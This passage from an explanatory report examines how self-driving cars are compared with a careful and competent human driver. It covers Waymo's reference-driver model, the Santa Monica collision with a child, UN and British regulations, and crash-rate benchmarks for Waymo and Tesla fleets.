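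For the third scenario, the researchers kept the same parameters and used a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right on red into the participant's path. Like the 26 participants in each version, the modelled driver mostly avoided a car that had stopped before turning and often hit one that had not. Its typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This is good evidence that the model applies beyond the situations used to tune it. However, the researchers gave it the right-of-way rule for this junction, as they had given it a suitable rule in each of the other scenarios. An engineer applying the model to a new kind of conflict would also have to supply the relevant rule.

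Schumann and colleagues also tested ADAPT, a model that learns to predict traffic from recordings, in the oncoming-car scenario. It did not capture human behaviour well, which they attribute to a simplistic training objective and a shortage of critical situations in its data. A model built from theories of perception and decision-making needs fewer examples of emergencies, but checking it still requires observing people in a few.

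The paper lists several other limits of the model. Other road users in it do not react to the driver, so it can't represent two drivers negotiating who goes first at a junction. Looming describes objects straight ahead, so the model would need something else to represent how people notice a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. It does not account for fog, glare or darkness, and it needs more work to handle several road users hidden behind other objects.

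### An ordinary driver as the standard

Waymo calls the model ReD, for "Reference Driver", and describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent human. The model is based on the behaviour of ordinary people in simulators, which Schumann and colleagues set out to reproduce, including the crashes.

The model is better than an ordinary driver in that it is never drunk or distracted, whereas about a tenth of the participants in the harder version of the Canadian scenario hit the turning car without any noticeable reaction. But it has other human weaknesses, which the researchers removed one at a time to measure their effects. Without the assumption that other drivers would obey the rules, the model avoided the turning car almost every time. With no uncertainty about where the other vehicle was going, it avoided every collision in both the oncoming-car and the junction scenarios. Giving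 it ten times as many plans to consider cut its crash rate in the worst oncoming-car case from 82 to 52 percent.

A driver model can avoid more collisions by behaving less like the participants. An engineer who wants to predict human behaviour should keep human weaknesses in the model, but it is less clear that a standard for approving cars should include them all. Some are unavoidable for anyone in the driver's position. Schumann and colleagues point out that a driver who swerves early and confidently around an oncoming car may hit it if it returns to its own lane. Others, such as assuming that a car will stop at a red light when it shows no sign of slowing, are habits that a careful driver might not have.

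The model's predictions also involve chance, so it does not simply classify a collision as preventable or unpreventable. In the worst oncoming-car case, it crashes in about four out of five runs. If an automated car crashes in that situation, the manufacturer could argue that a human probably would have too, and a critic could reply that some humans would not. Someone has to decide how often the reference driver must avoid a collision before it counts as preventable.

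Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, which uses ReD to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. Waymo therefore benefits if the reference driver reacts slightly too slowly. This is not evidence that it does, and the research was peer reviewed at *Nature Communications*. Waymo is also releasing the code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can run the model, but they would also need Waymo's record of a conflict to check a particular comparison.

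### A child steps out in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, because the journal did not accept the paper on the newer model until May.

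The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, confirms much of this account. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the same initial speed of 17 mph and reports that the nine-year-old girl had minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. These preliminary findings do not include the speed at impact or a comparison with a human, so both figures are Waymo's own.

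If they are right, the difference matters, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. A fully attentive human is also a fairly demanding comparison, because many real drivers would have been looking elsewhere. But a small difference in response time is enough to produce the whole gap in speed. Suppose the car and the modelled human both brake at a steady 7.6 m/s², as in the first UN model. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, and slowing to 6 mph takes 3.3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.1-metre difference in less than 0.3 seconds.

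The 14 mph figure should therefore come with a wide margin of error. With the same braking, a human who responded 0.2 seconds sooner than the modelled one would have hit the child at about 9 mph, and one who responded 0.2 seconds later would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Waymo's car did better than either, so the company's claim that it reacted faster than a human may well hold even with a fair amount of error in the model. But Waymo published only a single figure, without the response time or braking used to calculate it.

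The comparison also seems to start both drivers at the same speed, but a careful human could have approached more slowly and done better than Waymo's car without reacting any faster. Although the limit at the scene was 25 mph, the car had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier, at 8:30 on a school morning, and was passing a line of stopped cars. If the modelled human took one second to respond, a driver who responded equally fast but had been doing 15 mph would have hit the child at about 8 mph, assuming that she was in the same place. A driver doing 13 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

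techyes' *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* reports that federal investigators at NHTSA are examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Press reaction was mostly about the outcome and the company's tone. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) remarks that the girl could have been killed but was almost unharmed, while electrive's *It did brake* (2026) criticises the company for expressing no regret to the child or her family. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes the 14 mph figure to Waymo's own computer modelling. Testing that figure would require the model's inputs, such as when the child came into view.

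Waymo presents ReD as able to model a driver who anticipates risks and avoids entering conflicts, which a fairer comparison would need. The published version is not ready for this case. It sets the driver's preferred speed to the starting speed, so a simulation that began at 17 mph would not show whether a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand. The model's stated limitations also include pedestrians who step in from the side and road users hidden from view, and a child who runs out from between parked or queuing cars is both.

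## What laws and technical regulations require instead

UN rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, and British law uses nearly the same standard, "careful and competent". Neither requires the car to drive exactly as people do. Recent laws and regulations mostly don't specify how fast this human driver reacts or how hard they brake. Somebody has to choose those numbers before a reference driver can show whether a good human would have avoided a particular collision.

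### Two sets of UN rules

In June 2026, the UN forum voted on *UN Regulation No. 185*, which falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and *Global Technical Regulation No. 26*, which falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement should start adopting such rules, in whole or in part, into its own regulations or explain in writing why it can't.

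Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

The British Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) quotes the regulation's required level of safety as "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", which the regulation introduces only as "a general concept". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft global rules also require the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk. This condition doesn't mention human drivers, so a car that detected a cyclist in the dark and hit them anyway could fail it, even if a careful human would never have seen the cyclist.

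### How a manufacturer shows that a car is safe enough

The rules rely on a *safety case* rather than a single performance figure. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. At a UN meeting in March, Japan's representative said the drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a report on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

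In the case of the child behind the parked van, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids a collision whenever a competent and careful driver would. It could argue that the car slows down beside parked vehicles and brakes quickly, and support this with three kinds of test that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists: simulation, driving on a test track and driving on real roads. UN News reports that the manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible and submit its safety management to audits. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor and report their performance, and each car must carry a recorder for safety data.

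This approach is useful for black-box policies because monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But the claim about the child means little until somebody defines the driver it refers to.

### Manufacturers choose the good driver

That job falls largely to manufacturers. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance asking them to explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). In GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the revised proposal, the example approaches are to compare the car with a reference driver or with a set of behaviours expected of a good driver. Manufacturers can also combine approaches, and the proposal doesn't presume that any of them is better.

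The two model drivers in the older Regulation 157 give opposite results for the same cut-in, and a manufacturer could probably defend using either. Two manufacturers could therefore hold their cars to different standards even if both choose a reference driver.

Approval authorities can reject a weak definition, but they may not all agree on which definitions are weak. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval from one country is generally valid in the others, so a manufacturer might apply wherever the authority is most likely to accept its definition. The guidance should make decisions more uniform, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists its adoption as planned for March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect.

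techUK, a trade association for the technology industry, supports letting manufacturers define and demonstrate the required level, because it thinks no single metric suits every vehicle in every operational design domain. Wallace, of the US organisation Consumer Reports, wants the comparison with a human to rest on "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria", according to Collision Repair Mag. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Regulators could let the numbers differ between a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but require every manufacturer to publish the reaction time, braking and approach speed of its chosen driver.

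### Why Britain chose careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which they will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Through these principles, ministers must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second. If cheap automated taxis drew passengers away from trains, for example, the extra traffic could cause more crashes even if each taxi drove well.

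The standard followed several years of consultation. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Scottish Law Commission also recorded the view that all three options set the standard too low. The commissions left the choice to ministers, who proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver. In the consultation that followed, 56 percent of respondents supported this proposal and 39 percent opposed it.

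The Department for Transport considered a higher standard again in 2025. It now proposes to keep the careful and competent driver as the minimum, partly because nobody has defined anything higher. When it asked people to describe a better driver, they repeated many of the behaviours they had listed for a careful and competent one. It also expects that going beyond the UN rules would delay the vehicles and any safety benefit they bring. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

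The department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. The difference could be large, given how many road deaths involve drunk drivers. But the department does not give a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so it is unclear how much improvement it expects.

*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls for self-driving cars to be about ten times safer than human drivers overall, and no worse than them in any single operational design domain. It notes that human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. That figure includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a stronger objection to a standard based on the average driver than to one based on a careful driver. A tenfold improvement would also be very hard to demonstrate,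 because at the 2025 US death rate it would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

The second half of the proposal is more useful because it would stop a manufacturer from using an excellent record on dry motorways to hide a poor one in city rain. But it would also require enough miles in each set of conditions.

### Ten draft principles

The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. It identified five themes in what people had told it about careful and competent driving: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It turned these into principles and added two specific to automated vehicles, which are the last two in the table.

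| Draft principle | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions |
| Keep control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, even during unexpected events |
| Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Acting in time to avoid or reduce harm |
| Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keeping safe margins |
| Behave predictably | Driving in a way that others understand, and signalling clearly |
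| Improve road safety for all | No disproportionate increase in risk for any group |
| Interact safely with all road users | Consideration for those most at risk, such as children and cyclists |
| Interact safely with emergency services | Detecting their instructions and responding safely |
| Stay within design limits | A strategy for when the vehicle might exceed them |
| Take account of the territory | Human data from comparable places and suitable British drivers |

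These principles sometimes determine what a car should do when recordings of human driving do not. Under the Highway Code, drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they have already crossed the line or are so close that pulling up might cause an accident. The car 35 metres from the line can stop without braking harshly, so it should normally stop, even though many people would drive on. A car that copied the whole population of drivers would repeatedly break this rule.

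Other principles need more judgement. The requirements to predict hazards and to be considerate around children clearly apply to the speed of Waymo's car near the school in Santa Monica, but they don't specify a speed. An examiner who would have driven at 13 mph and one who would have driven at 17 mph could apply the same principles and reach different verdicts.

The principles can also conflict. Where most drivers go slightly over the speed limit, a car that obeys it may be less predictable to the drivers behind. The draft does not rank its principles, though the department would probably not authorise a car that sped to match the surrounding traffic.

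Under the last principle, if a manufacturer uses data from human drivers, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. This partly settles whose driving counts, but it is hard to apply. All four drivers in Qin and colleagues' simulator ran red lights, so a developer who removed every rule-breaker would have had no data left. Removing only the violations would keep the rest of the data, but the resulting composite driver would follow the rules more consistently than any of the four. Crash rates for such drivers are also hard to calculate, because police may know that a driver in a crash was drunk, but there is rarely a record of how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

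The department left explainability out of the draft principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better. A vehicle that behaved well enough could therefore satisfy the principles even if nobody could explain how its network reaches decisions.

### Behaviour first, outcomes later

Under the British scheme, authorisation depends mainly on how the vehicle behaves. The Secretary of State considers outcomes such as collisions later, in an annual report on how the whole self-driving fleet has performed.

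Government agencies have adapted the assessment framework that British driving examiners use to cover automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter the official training programme for driving examiners. This definition is unusually concrete about which human to use, because an engineer could find such people and watch them drive.

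Some people asked the department for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because British trials are too small to produce enough data, risk varies between types of road, and police collision records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures would also arrive too late to help with the initial authorisation.

The concern about data is justified. Suppose a pilot has 50 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year, or 1.5 million miles in total. At US rates, a year without a police-reported crash would not quite be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take about 180 years without one.

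The department therefore infers that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and Britain's roads will become safer. A driving examiner makes a similar inference about a learner, but can expect human abilities to carry over from one situation to another, since a person who stops for a pedestrian at a crossing will usually try to stop for one elsewhere. Autoware's good record at crosswalks did not carry over to pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. A test taken from human driving exams needs many more variations when it is used on a neural network.

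After authorisation, a fall in total deaths can also conceal increased harm to a particular group. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians over a certain distance, while an automated fleet kills three occupants and four pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but pedestrian deaths double. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues for weighing regulatory, legal and ethical issues as well as net risk. The British draft partly does this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

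Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Based on following distance alone, a random crash would rank as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time. This measure could help regulators notice a fleet that is becoming more dangerous, but crashes are so rare that most of the driving it flagged would still end safely.

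### What the public understood by the phrase

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. Participants heard from experts, discussed driving scenarios, and sorted the kinds of evidence a manufacturer might offer.

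Participants broadly supported the benchmark, but many found its wording vague. One driver from Stirling, who eventually rejected it, called it "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark". Participants also disagreed about how many humans would meet it. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

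Support depended heavily on how the researchers presented the standard. People accepted it only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, and a graph presenting it as a "golden standard" seems to have increased their confidence. The researchers recommend defining it as the level of the very best drivers. The department's explanation describes a less demanding standard, which mainly excludes careless, impaired or distracted drivers. The workshops are therefore better evidence of support for requiring exceptionally good driving than for the standard in the draft. The researchers chose participants to bring out a range of views, so the findings don't show how common each view is in Britain.

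Participants described good driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and considering other people, more readily than in terms of crash statistics. This fits the department's choice to build the principles around behaviour. But the evidence participants trusted most included real-world safety outcomes and independent certification, and they said they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. They also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents in the scenarios, which may be more than any real driver could manage.

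### Disagreement about who checks the safety case

The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists seven vehicle or technology developers, nine insurance organisations and eleven safety or road-user groups, but no academic institutions. Of the 53 respondents who answered a question about how to use the principles before deployment, 45 percent agreed with the department's approach and 23 percent disagreed.

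Some critics thought the approach relied too much on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with how governments license human drivers and regulate medicines. A manufacturer knows its system best, so it has to supply most of the evidence, but it also benefits from choosing a lenient reference driver or an easy set of scenarios. Independent assessors could reduce this problem by choosing some of the scenarios and keeping them secret until the test.

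Respondents also disagreed about whether to compare cars with humans before deployment. Some wanted evidence that a car meets human benchmarks. Others doubted that there is a practical way to show this, given the data it would need. They proposed checking the quality of the design, engineering and testing first, then comparing crash rates once the cars had driven far enough to make that possible. Good engineering makes failures less likely, but checking it doesn't show how a car compares with a careful driver. Under this proposal, other road users would bear some of the risk while the data accumulated.

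### Rules outside Europe

China's representative at the UN talks said in January that its corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. More detail could make it easier to tell whether a car complies, but detailed rules can also miss unforeseen situations.

In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. The proposed topics resemble those in the UN rules and include safety cases, safety management and the behaviours a system should be capable of. A separate NHTSA notice, *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), concerns how 81 existing federal safety standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. Such standards mostly cover a vehicle's equipment and crash protection,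 so adapting them would remove obstacles to cars without steering wheels but wouldn't determine how carefully a car should pass a school.

### Black boxes under the new rules

The UN rules will probably change too. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes them in the federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some assessment provisions in Regulation 185 have no corresponding requirement, and that some requirements have no specific provisions for assessing them. An authority could therefore lack an agreed way to check whether a car meets those requirements.

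Japan has asked regulators to consider whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. It lists three concerns: limited visibility into how the systems reach decisions, and difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and in finding the cause of an accident. Limited visibility affects whether an assessor can trust a safety case before approval, because a good result in one test is weaker evidence about the next if nobody knows what produced it. The other two concerns matter more after a collision, when investigators need to know whether a similar one is likely. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In the meantime, a manufacturer can seek approval for an end-to-end system under rules that do not yet address these concerns specifically.

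## What the records of deployed fleets show

Driverless taxis in American cities have driven far enough for researchers to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Crash rates measure outcomes, but individual cases, such as a car that passes a stopped school bus, also show how the cars behave when nobody gets hurt. Researchers need both kinds of record to judge whether a fleet that crashes less than people also drives like them.

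### Counting the same crashes on both sides

A *human benchmark* is a crash rate for human drivers, adjusted to be comparable with that of an automated fleet. The first adjustment is for what counts as a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. Figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which miss many minor crashes because few people call the police about a scraped bumper.

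The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, dealt with this by reading the companies' reports one at a time. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes, maybe or no, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024.

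| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes in the study | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row is the study's main result, and the other two follow from the same data. The first row is an unfair comparison, because it includes Waymo's scrapes but not those of human drivers. The judgements seem reasonable, since companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

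Another method is to estimate the number of unreported human crashes and add them to the count. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate by about 47 percent. That estimate is national, and underreporting may differ from city to city.

Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look 74 percent worse.

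### Matching the streets and the hours

Crash rates also depend on where people drive. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Its own cars have similar rates in the two cities, 0.56 and 0.67, but these are 71 percent below the benchmark in Phoenix and 90 percent below it in San Francisco.

The San Francisco figure depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo adjusts for them and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is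 47 percent below 1.27, compared with 90 percent below Waymo's own benchmark, but the 47 percent figure is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. When Teoh and colleagues counted only reportable crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, they found a 76 percent reduction, although Waymo had just five such crashes.

The mileage of human drivers is also uncertain. In Phoenix, the official estimate of miles driven fell from 24.3 billion in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of drivers in reported crashes hardly changed. The human crash rate therefore rose by 22 percent in a year, perhaps only because of an error in the mileage data. Teoh and colleagues used the figures anyway, after checking that doing so did not affect the overall conclusion.

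Human crash rates also vary with the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with detailed traffic counts in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study published on Waymo's website. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to five times the average on weekdays and about three to six times at weekends. People driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark adjusted for this difference, compared with a reduction of roughly 69 to 75 percent without the adjustment.

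### Drunk drivers and the spread of risk

Crash rates are high at night partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. Matching the human benchmark to the hours when robotaxis drive therefore includes more drunk drivers in it. That benchmark is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace the cars now on the road at 2 a.m., but it is wrong for testing whether a car matches a careful and competent driver.

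Both Waymo and IIHS include impaired and distracted drivers in their benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to compare a fleet with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. The second comparison is harder without records of how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

A small group of dangerous drivers can greatly raise the average crash rate. Suppose a tenth of all miles are driven by people who crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If the other drivers average one crash over some distance, the overall average for that distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes. A fleet that exactly matched this average would crash nearly twice as often as the drivers responsible for 90 percent of the miles.

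The real spread in crash risk among drivers is difficult to measure because an individual driver crashes too rarely. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a one-in-three chance of at least one police-reported crash in ten years. Even if all drivers were equally safe, about a third of them would have a crash on their record after ten years. Vehicles also differ. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. These figures imply that people in recent models had about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

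Waymo would still have an advantage under a much stricter benchmark. If impaired and reckless drivers caused half of the injury crashes in its benchmark, removing those crashes but none of the miles would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82 percent to 64 percent. Impaired and reckless drivers would have to cause around four fifths of all injury crashes for the remaining drivers to match Waymo. That seems unlikely, but nobody has published a crash rate for careful and competent drivers in these cities.

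### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. The company's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
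| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, about 183, 80 and 3, and on the assumption that the benchmark is exact. They therefore reflect uncertainty from chance but not from the choices described above, which can matter more. For an earlier total of 127 million miles, Scanlon and colleagues calculated intervals of 77 to 88 percent for injuries, 80 to 93 percent for airbag deployments and 78 to 100 percent for serious injuries.

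Injuries are lower partly because driverless cars are often empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars are not the whole explanation, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

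Waymo chose its own benchmark, so the IIHS result is an important independent check. Both results show a large reduction, though they differ on its size. The IIHS interval for the reduction in all reportable crashes is 60 to 75 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 3 percent higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion.

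### Outcomes with too few events

There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, so it does not report fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but the human rate would have produced only 1.1. A fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo could show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence only if it had been involved in no more than one.

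The data on serious-injury crashes are conclusive for all cities combined, but not for every city on its own. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had none, but a driver with the human crash rate would also have none about 15 percent of the time. Some types of crash are also too rare to support a firm comparison. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected for human drivers, and the difference is not significant. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher than for human drivers. Waymo's larger and more recent count does show a clear reduction, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

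The record pools every version of the software since the service began. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles by version would weaken each comparison. The cities get little snow, so the record hardly covers winter driving.

### Tesla's figures and their baseline

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for a different kind of system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates but needs a human to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Next Web reports that Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on. The comparison figures below for people driving Teslas themselves come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

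| Human drivers used as the baseline | Miles per major collision | Implied reduction with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 88% |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 | 84% |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million | 58% |

Changing the baseline reduces the result from roughly eight times fewer collisions to less than two and a half times fewer. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data, reports 71 to 90 percent fewer major collisions compared with vehicles without active safety features.

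Even comparisons within the fleet can mislead, because drivers decide when to use the system. If they turn it on for easy stretches of road and drive the difficult ones themselves, it will have fewer collisions per mile even if it drives no better than they do. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, also criticises the comparison with the country as a whole, where the drivers, vehicles and roads are different. In Tesla's baseline, the collision rate is 2.97 times as high off the highway as on it, whereas NHTSA reports death rates 1.92 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. Koopman multiplies the two to get a discrepancy of 5.7, which he argues could outweigh the claimed advantage. But the calculation compares collisions with deaths, and rural crashes tend to be deadlier because they happen at higher speeds. The discrepancy is a good reason to ask Tesla how it classifies roads, but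 it doesn't show that the baseline is wrong by a factor of 5.7.

These figures measure the driver and the policy together. A careful driver who takes over before every mistake could give a poor policy an excellent record. Senator Markey's office has published a letter questioning whether the data support Tesla's public claims.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin. Fortune (2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, and calculates that this is about four times the human rate by Tesla's baseline and eight times by NHTSA's. The second figure assumes one crash per 500,000 miles, which is close to the national rate of crashes. Using the rate of crashed vehicles instead lowers the ratio to about five. It would be lower still if some of the 14 crashes were too minor for a person to report. The service may well be worse than human drivers, but 14 crashes are too few to tell by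 how much.

### Fewer crashes, and different ones

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than people do, so they don't drive exactly like people. At Waymo's benchmark rate, a human driver has a 98 percent chance of at least one injury crash in a million miles, compared with 49 percent for a Waymo car. The total variation distance between human and Waymo driving over a million miles is therefore at least 0.49, the difference between those probabilities.

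The mix of crashes differs too. Each rear-end collision between two human drivers has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so people do each equally often. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymo cars were struck from behind in 13 rear-end collisions and struck another car in two. Other cars still ran into them 40 percent less often per mile than they ran into human drivers, which weighs against the worry that Waymo cars brake in ways people don't expect, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

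Jang compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' own descriptions, and it matched the coded records on crash type only 74 percent of the time. Jang's checks suggest that such errors do not explain the single-vehicle result, but the result for turns is less secure.

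Jang also finds that automated cars are much more often stationary than human-driven ones when another vehicle hits them. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary in 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Some of these automated cars may have stopped in time to make the crash milder, and others may have stopped where no human would, but the statistics do not distinguish between these cases.

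To drive better than humans, a car may have to drive differently from them. An earlier IIHS analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, concluded that perceiving better than humans and never being incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. To avoid the rest, developers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, which many human drivers don't do.

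### Rolling through a stop sign

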